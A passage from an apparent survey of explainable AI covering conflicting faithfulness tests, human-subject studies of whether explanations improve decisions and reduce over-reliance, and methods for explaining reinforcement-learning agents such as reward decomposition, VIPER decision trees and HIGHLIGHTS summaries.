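The attributions in the top row exactly match the effect of removing each feature, which is all infidelity measures here. But the two features with the largest individual effects produce a score of only 1 by themselves. This happens even though the model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the score.

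Such conflicts also arise with real models. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied checks that psychologists use on questionnaires to several tests of saliency maps. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they found that the tests correlated only weakly and that a method one test ranked highest often came last on another. Some results also depended heavily on settings that the tests' inventors had not documented. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked such tests using decision trees, for which the correct explanations are known, and concluded that the tests were "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

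Chan and colleagues (2022) were more positive about tests for text. They measured how often each test scored a faithful explanation above a random one, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness did so more often than the others. This is useful evidence that the two tests detect something real, but beating random words is a weak requirement, and the result doesn't help with the guarantor.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. This stops a developer from quoting only favorable results, but it leaves an auditor with a list of conflicting numbers.

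### Choosing a test to fit the claim

Shanklin and colleagues also try to explain why the tests conflict and how to choose between them. They break each test into three parts:

- *Comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
- *Assessment* is the rule for what counts as a good response to each one.
- *Aggregation* is the way the tester combines the results, usually by taking the mean.

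In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where ω is a comparison drawn from the distribution ν, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form and show that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original did:

| Test | Comparison | Good response | Aggregation |
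|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a random change | Attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen words deleted | Score falls | Mean |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed in turn | Score falls early | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score changes, up or down | Mean |
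| Sufficiency | Only chosen words kept | Score stays high | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in turn | Score recovers early | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Score hardly changes | Mean |

The two prediction gaps come from OpenXAI. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. Everyone who uses these tests agrees that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, but a list of words or numbers doesn't specify which behaviour it describes. Listing "guarantor" could mean that the guarantor was necessary for the model's output or that it was enough to produce it. Until someone specifies which is meant, the explanation is neither accurate nor inaccurate. On this view, better measurement can't resolve the conflict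 between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because each correctly measures a different thing.

The argument applies only to attributions and selected features that are tested by comparing a model's outputs. Some researchers would call an explanation faithful only if it described the model's internal calculation, as circuit tracing tries to do. The framework doesn't resolve this disagreement about what faithfulness is.

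Shanklin and colleagues use the notice that American lenders send to refused applicants as their case study. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons it lists, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, and lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to picking the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation, so in choosing the procedure the bank has in effect also chosen a test of faithfulness.

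They then examine two choices within that test, one of which is the reference applicant. A notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, the official interpretation suggests comparison with people who only just passed, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. These points favour a reference close to the cut-off. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' own illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

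The choice would affect applicant B, who has no job, no home and a recent default. Compared with the approved applicant who scores 0.8, B loses 0.35 for the job, 0.25 for the home and 0.2 for the default, so a notice with three reasons would list them all. Compared with the closer reference applicant, who scores 0.6 and also has a default, B falls short only on the job and the home, the two things B needs for approval.

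The other choice is how to treat joint effects. Dividing them among the factors avoids counting the same points twice, but it can lower the ranking of the factor whose correction would help the applicant most, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of the short credit history and heavy credit use. The lending rules don't settle this choice, so Shanklin and colleagues leave it open and put off examining the assessment and aggregation.

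The framework can rule out some tests for a given use, but it may leave more than one. A lender could also start with a test its explanations pass, then look for an interpretation of those explanations that justifies using that test. A regulator could prevent this by requiring lenders to state what their explanations mean before they run the tests.

### The search for one best explanation

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) also begin with conflicting tests but take the opposite approach. They put ten tests into a common notation, argue that a single explanation can be the best on all ten, and train a neural network to produce it. The network learns from existing methods' explanations, filtered to keep those that do well on all ten tests. It also learns to make its attributions correlate with the effects of removing features. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, it had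 the best overall results on the ten tests.

The proof assumes that the ideal explanation exists, meaning one that correlates with the model's responses at least as well as any other, whichever sets of features the tester removes. This assumption fails for the guarantor model. Suppose the tester runs three tests, removing nothing, the guarantor alone, and both the guarantor and the deposit. The score drops by 0, 0 and 1, so the explanation that correlates best gives the deposit all the credit and the guarantor 0. If the second test removes the deposit alone, all the credit goes to the guarantor instead, so no single pair of attributions is best in both cases.

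Guo and colleagues' experimental results don't depend on the proof, and a method that does well on ten tests at once may be useful. But they used those same tests to select the training examples, so good scores on them are weaker evidence than good scores on a test that played no part in training. Randomising the model's weights would be one such test, and a hard one, because DeepFaith, once trained, produces explanations from the input alone. Its explanations would stay exactly the same until someone retrained DeepFaith.

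## Testing explanations with people

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section and still be useless to the loan officer who reads it. Finding out takes an experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* tests use real users and real tasks, such as loan officers deciding loan applications.
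- *Human-grounded* tests give lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- *Functionally grounded* tests use no people, only a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as the number of rules in a list.

Tests with real users give the strongest evidence, but professionals' time is expensive. Lay people cost less and are easier to recruit in large numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are most appropriate once experiments have shown that what they measure matters to people, or when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical. For example, before a bank counts a shorter rule list as an improvement, an experiment should have shown that loan officers work better with shorter lists. Tests of faithfulness are a partial exception, since whether an explanation is true of the model doesn't depend on who reads it.

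### What a study can measure

*Simulatability* is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an output and say what change to the input would produce a different one, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

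Researchers can also measure whether people catch the model's errors and whether they make better decisions with its help. It is easiest to ask people how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with the explanation, but these ratings can rise while results on the other measures stay the same or get worse.

Suppose loan officers decide 100 applications with a model that recommends the right decision on 80 of them. One group sees only the recommendations and another also sees explanations, which make the officers more inclined to agree:

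| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 84 | 92 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

The officers with explanations agree with the model more often than the officers without them, and would probably say they trust it more. But their decisions are no better, and they catch 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, compared with 8 for the other officers.

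### What a sound experiment needs

A study needs one control group that works without the model and, as in DARPA's planned evaluation, another that sees the model's answer but no explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The maps added less than one point, which was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only result, readers could not tell how much of the total six-point gain came from the maps.

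Another useful control is a false explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in 10 cases without telling the doctors. If doctors do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

The model must also be wrong in some of the cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that included only correct advice, a limitation its authors acknowledge. In the loan example, a study with only correct advice would find that explanations raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* tested AI advice without explanations, and the AI's list left out the correct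 diagnosis in 8 of 16 written cases. Including so many errors makes them easier to study, but it may also make doctors warier than they would be with a more accurate system.

Participants should resemble the intended users, and the task should resemble their work. Few studies are as realistic as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, in which physicians examined mannequins in a simulated intensive care unit and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them for prescriptions.

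Researchers should choose their main outcomes before they see the data. If explanations have no effect and a team tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

### Readable models and an apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw the model as a black box. The models gave identical predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

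In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

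Participants also reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box. This difference disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, but the difference in correcting the error remained.

The experiments cover only lay users doing one task with one linear model. They also offer some support for readable models, because the researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and working out where it would fail, which would have been harder with a black box. A formula may therefore help someone who has time to study the model more than someone who has to price the next apartment.

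### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many studies have found that people make better decisions with a model that explains its predictions than they do alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies and points out that in all of them the model alone did better than the person and model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% with help, while the model was 87% accurate. When the model is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look helpful.

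Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer law school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, the model was 84% accurate, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence were 89% accurate. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the model's answer, accuracy was 88%, not a significant change. In all three tasks, no explanation, even one written by a person, made people significantly more accurate than seeing the model's answer and confidence alone.

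On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes.

Participants liked some of the explanations even though the explanations didn't improve their decisions, so researchers who relied on ratings would have recommended explanations that didn't help. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the best-rated explanations, which a person had written, called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The gaps were 16 and 18 points on the other two tasks.

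Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Including an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give less attention to the effect of explanations.

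That advice may go too far, because the analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, users and AI systems, and it puts all explanations in one category. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on things like the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Bansal and colleagues' result is more direct evidence, because they randomly assigned people doing the same task to see explanations or not.

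Another finding suggests why explanations may do little for novices. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI alone was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

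### Newer evidence from language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments on generative AI. By late October it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The results were similar overall to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better on its own (g = −0.35).

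This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The difference may be real, since an explanation from a language model can contain facts that the user needs. But the comparison is again between experiments, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. The team also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. And the gain is measured against people working alone, so it could be larger simply because people agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were, as in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

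Workers from online platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Much of the evidence on explanations comes from such workers, which is a reason for caution about it.

### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

Developers also use explanations to look for spurious features, such as a hospital watermark on an X-ray. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a planted tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions.

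The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. None of the explanations was effective for detecting the problem among people who got no warning. In the warned group, there was evidence only that TCAV was effective, and only when the signal was visible. But whoever runs TCAV must already suspect the signal. In separate tests without people, feature attributions sometimes pointed to a planted signal that the model wasn't using.

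*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for finding unknown signals, but bases this claim on a metric computed without users. Software that compares the heat maps of a faulty model with those of a sound one may detect a difference that a developer would miss when looking at only the faulty model's maps.

### Clinicians and a biased model

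The largest medical experiment described here tested whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI, to establish a baseline (HealthDay News, 2023). For the cases with AI, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone (The Hospitalist).

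Patient Safety Learning (2023) summarises a survey in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses with the help of a model. With a standard model and its explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. This gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. With a systematically biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points below the baseline, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Lack of medical training can't account for this failure, but the participants might have been more careful with real patients.

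Stronger studies are scarce in medical imaging too. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and LRP for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy. Neither result shows that doctors would make fewer mistakes with these explanations.

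### Reducing over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following a model when it is wrong. Explanations can encourage it because a reason makes an answer more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations made listeners agree even when the explanations were wrong. Ignoring good advice is also an error, so a remedy that only makes people more suspicious may not improve their decisions.

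One remedy is to ask for the user's own judgement first. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate all the prices before they learned about the model. They then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $900,000 and settles on $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. But people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's errors. Everyone in this experiment gave their own estimate first, so there was no randomised comparison with people who didn't. The earlier participants had also guessed the model's prediction before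 giving a price, which may have pulled their answers towards it.

Asking users for their own answer before showing the AI's advice makes them judge every case twice, and they may cling to a bad first guess or dislike the process. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach, as well as making people wait for the AI's advice or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A bank that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the designs that worked best.

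A warning can direct attention to unusual cases. In the fourth apartment experiment, with 800 people, a red message pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model more, and those who were also shown the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who weren't. But the researchers had created the strange apartments, so they knew where to put the warnings. A bank would need software to detect unusual applications, and too many false alarms could teach loan officers to ignore the warnings.

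Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the model's confidence. People always saw reasons for the model's answer, and when the model was unsure, they also saw reasons for the next most likely one. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain answers, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. They still had to work out the right answer after rejecting the model's, and they got no extra help when the model was confident and wrong.

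The model can also decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied this for chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome. The model was more accurate than physicians on easier X-rays but less accurate on difficult ones. Having the model read first and defer to physicians when uncertain worked better than using either alone. This approach doesn't depend on explanations, but nobody checks the model's confident mistakes. If a bank did this, an applicant whom the model confidently refused would never reach a loan officer.

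### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human evaluation. The team reviewed these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some form of human study.

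The real share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". Bansal and colleagues' abstract contains "user studies" but none of the listed phrases, so the search would apparently have missed their experiment with 1,626 people. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated a method with users.

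Some papers don't need a human study. A proof about the limits of Shapley values involves no claim about users, and a scientist who uses an explanation to discover a physical mechanism can check the mechanism directly. Suh and colleagues accept the exception for scientific discovery but think such papers are a small minority. Their search didn't separate papers that claim to help users from other papers, so the 0.7% figure doesn't measure how many claims about users lack evidence.

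The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some used only two or three experts, and some used students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was for. DARPA's programme graded its teams' studies on choices like these. In many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read, researchers did little more than ask participants whether they thought the method was explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

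## Explaining agents that act over many steps

An agent takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. The bank's loan model, by contrast, gives each applicant one score, and refusing applicant A has no effect on who applies next. Most research on explaining agents is about *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

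At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in a video game, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

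$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the *action value* as the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big]$$

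Many agents learn to estimate Q and take the action with the highest estimated Q. The attribution methods from earlier sections can then use Q as the score, but this raises two new complications.

An agent may choose an action for its effect many steps later. For example, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, it should give up a reward of 5 now to get 10 in three steps. The later reward may not be visible in the current state.

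The agent's actions also determine the inputs it receives later. A surrogate that is wrong about 1% of loan applicants keeps that error rate, but a surrogate for a driving agent that is wrong 1% of the time may steer off the road and then have to act in states unlike any in its training data.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of steps or a whole policy. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions and only 11 on sequences.

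### Which parts of the state mattered

Most explanations of single actions adapt methods built for classifiers. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues used a form of occlusion on agents that play Atari games. They blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured the effect on the policy and, separately, on the agent's expected return. This gave two heat maps, which can differ because a region can affect the expected return without affecting the choice of action.

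Other researchers hide whole objects instead of patches. Saulières reproduces a map made this way for a move to the right in *Ms. Pac-Man*. It highlights the character and the pills on the path to her right, but not the icon for a spare life. The map shows that hiding the highlighted objects changed the agent's output, but it doesn't establish that she went right to eat the pills. Atrey and colleagues (2020) tested interpretations of this kind by altering the game itself.

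A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the actual one, but in which the agent would have acted differently. Olson and colleagues (2021) trained one network to remove information about the action from a game image, and another to rebuild the image for a different action. When the agent moved Ms. Pac-Man right, the image meant to make it move left didn't contain Ms. Pac-Man at all. A later method by Huber and colleagues (2023) produced an image with her partly visible on the left of the maze. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) look for counterfactual states that the agent could reach through its own actions, which is similar to recourse for a loan applicant.

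### What the agent expected to gain

None of these methods shows what an action was for. *Reward decomposition* does so by dividing the reward into named types before training. The agent learns a separate Q for each type and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent can go left or right:

| | Food | Danger | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 8 | −5 | 3 |
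| Left minus right | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The agent goes left because an advantage of 4 on danger outweighs a loss of 2 on food. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. When there are many types of reward, they shorten it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If going left also gained 1 for saving time, the short version would still include only danger, since the advantage of 4 already outweighs the loss of 2.

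This explanation is faithful in an important way, because the agent makes its choice from the same numbers. But it doesn't show what in the state made the right-hand path dangerous. The numbers are also predictions, so the explanation will look the same if the path is safe and the agent has learned a wrong value for it.

The reward values alone are a poor guide to which type of reward will dominate. In a Pac-Man study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the agent got 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, between 20 and 160 for each ghost it ate, and −10 for dying. With no extra weight on any type, the trained agent concentrated on the normal pills, presumably because there were so many of them.

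Two actions can also have equal Q values but lead to different places. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) has the agent learn, alongside Q, a map of the states it expects to visit after each action. In a small taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. An ordinary Q-learning agent stores only the Q values, so the routes can't be recovered from it afterwards. For agents that use deep networks, the maps are only approximate.

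### A causal model of a strategy game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues use a causal graph to connect an action to its purpose. They drew one by hand for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. In the graph, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects how many units the agent has, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. While the agent trained, the team estimated the size of each effect from its recorded steps.

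To answer a "why" question, the method follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links. For a "why not" question, it does the same for the alternative action and reports the difference. In the paper's example, someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and the model puts the ideal number at three. The answer is that the agent preferred to build a supply depot to have more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

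The team tested these explanations on 120 people recruited online, split into four equal groups. One group saw the explanations and another saw a more detailed version. The third saw simpler statements that an action was likely to increase some variable, and the fourth saw only the game. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

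| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the bottom two groups did little better than that. The causal group's lead over both was statistically significant, but the lead of the group given the detailed version was not. The averages hardly changed when "I don't know" earned no points. Under that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people with none.

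The explanations made no significant difference to trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case greater trust would have been a mistake.

The study measured simulatability and satisfaction but not faithfulness. The arrows describe how the game works, and the method does not examine how the agent's network chooses actions. It would therefore give the same explanation for an agent that built depots out of habit as for one that built them to support an army.

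The team checked whether the causal model could predict the agent's next action, assuming that the agent does whatever has the biggest effect. The model was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. Even high accuracy doesn't prove that the model's account of the agent's reasons is correct, because a wrong account can still predict the agent's actions.

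Drawing the graph by hand also limits the method to environments that someone understands well. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, instead learn the graph from recorded play. They add that arrows tied to actions become trivial in games with many units, because an attack unit can only attack.

One study uses a strategy game whose state is a 16-by-16 grid with 27 features in each cell. It reduces this state to a short list of counts, such as how many ranged units each side has. It then estimates how each count affects changes in the others while holding the rest fixed, and keeps a link if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. Experts still choose what to count, and the estimates can be wrong if the list omits an important cause.

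### Finding where a game was lost

Explanations of sequences get the least attention, although someone reviewing a lost game usually wants to know where it went wrong. EDGE, a 2021 method described by Saulières, trains a separate model to predict an episode's final reward and reports the steps that mattered most to the prediction. For a lost game of Pong, it marks each frame with a colour that shows its importance.

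A step can help predict a loss without being the mistake that caused it. In a game like Pong, the point is certain to be lost once the ball is out of the paddle's reach, but the agent made its mistake earlier.

Replaying the game from an earlier step is a more direct test. In a 2022 method from Alabdulkarim and Riedl, the user proposes a different action, the agent's policy chooses the actions after that, and the explanation compares the new sequence with the original by type of reward. The result depends on how well the agent plays after the change, so a move that would have won the game for an expert can look bad if the agent follows it with poor ones.

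An agent can also explain an action by forecasting its rewards. Towers and colleagues (2024) have the agent predict each of the next n rewards instead of only their discounted total, Q. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that expects nothing for three steps and then 10 has a Q of 7.29. The forecast distinguishes it from an agent that expects 2.12 at each of four steps, which has the same Q. People can also check the forecast as the game goes on. If the agent predicted 10 at the fourth step and got nothing, its reason for the action was wrong.

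### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Explaining a whole policy often means fitting a surrogate to it. The usual approach of copying a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs works badly here, because the surrogate's mistakes lead it to states the original agent never visited. The DAGGER algorithm (2011) deals with this by running the surrogate and recording what the original agent would have done in each state the surrogate reached. It then adds these actions to the training data and fits the surrogate again.

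VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapts this method to decision trees and gives each state a weight for how costly a mistake there could be:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the original agent's policy. For an agent that always takes its best action, a state with two actions whose Q values are 10 and 9 has a weight of 1. If the values are 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER samples that state ten times as often as the first when building the tree's training set.

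The paper uses an invented environment to show why agreement with the original agent is a poor target for a surrogate. A surrogate that copies the agent in every state but one gets no reward, while another that disagrees with it almost everywhere gets nearly the full reward.

On Atari Pong, the original network and a VIPER tree with 769 nodes both won every point in their test games. The smallest DAGGER tree to do so had 7,967 nodes. The trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the image. A tree with a single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

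Trees are also easier to check than networks. Bastani and colleagues built a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. They then used software that covers all the allowed starting positions at once, and they found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. After they either added one rule at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the software proved that the tree never loses.

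The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the surrogate tree, despite its perfect test score, had a fault that the network lacked. A proof about the tree therefore does not apply to the network. The proof is most useful if the tree replaces the network, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

A tree with 769 nodes is still too large to read in practice. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through the calculations of deep VIPER trees themselves. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees also don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. For a simulated running robot, the VIPER paper's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% lower than the network.

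### Programs and state machines

A program can be shorter than a tree because it can use arithmetic, loops and named steps. Some researchers search for a program that imitates a trained network, usually in a small language designed for the task. The small language keeps the search manageable but limits the program to the operations its designers included. Others fit a tree whose tests can combine several features, then convert it into Python.

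State machines suit agents with memory. Suppose a robot has to check a room once and then leave. The doorway looks the same before and after the check, so a decision tree that uses only the current view can't pick the right action both times. A state machine can have one node for "not yet checked" and another for "checked", each with its own action. Koul and colleagues (2019) extract state machines from recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

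For larger policies, Topin and Veloso (2019) group similar states together and draw arrows between the groups, labelled with the probability of moving from one to the next. The graph summarizes where the agent tends to go, but it averages over differences within each group.

### Showing the moments that matter

A *policy summary* shows people examples of an agent's behaviour, much like a highlights reel from a football match. The method known as HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, chooses the states where the best and worst actions differ most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its formula:

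$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes its best action, this is the same as VIPER's weight. HIGHLIGHTS goes through simulated play and keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. It also saves the steps just before and after each state so that viewers can follow what happened. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, to avoid showing many near-identical situations.

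Amir and Amir tested the method with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who watched the highlights could correctly judge which agents were better, and the method did better than the other summaries in the study.

The formula can also rate uninteresting states as important. Suppose a driving agent can stay in its lane (Q = 10), change lanes (9.9) or swerve into the barrier (−50). The difference between the best and worst values is 60, although the only real choice is between two almost equally good options. At nearly every moment on a motorway, some available action would cause a crash, so the formula would rate nearly every state as important. Some later versions use the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is only 0.1 here.

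Both measures rely on the agent's own estimates. If an agent hasn't learned that a junction is dangerous, it assigns similar values to all its actions there, and the summary leaves out the scene the viewer most needed to see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents and shows the states where they would act differently, which could reveal the junction if the second agent had learned to slow down there.

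### Recurring behaviour and teams

Some complaints about an agent don't fit any of the three targets. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well but plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so there is no single action to explain. An explanation of the whole policy would mostly cover songs nobody complained about.

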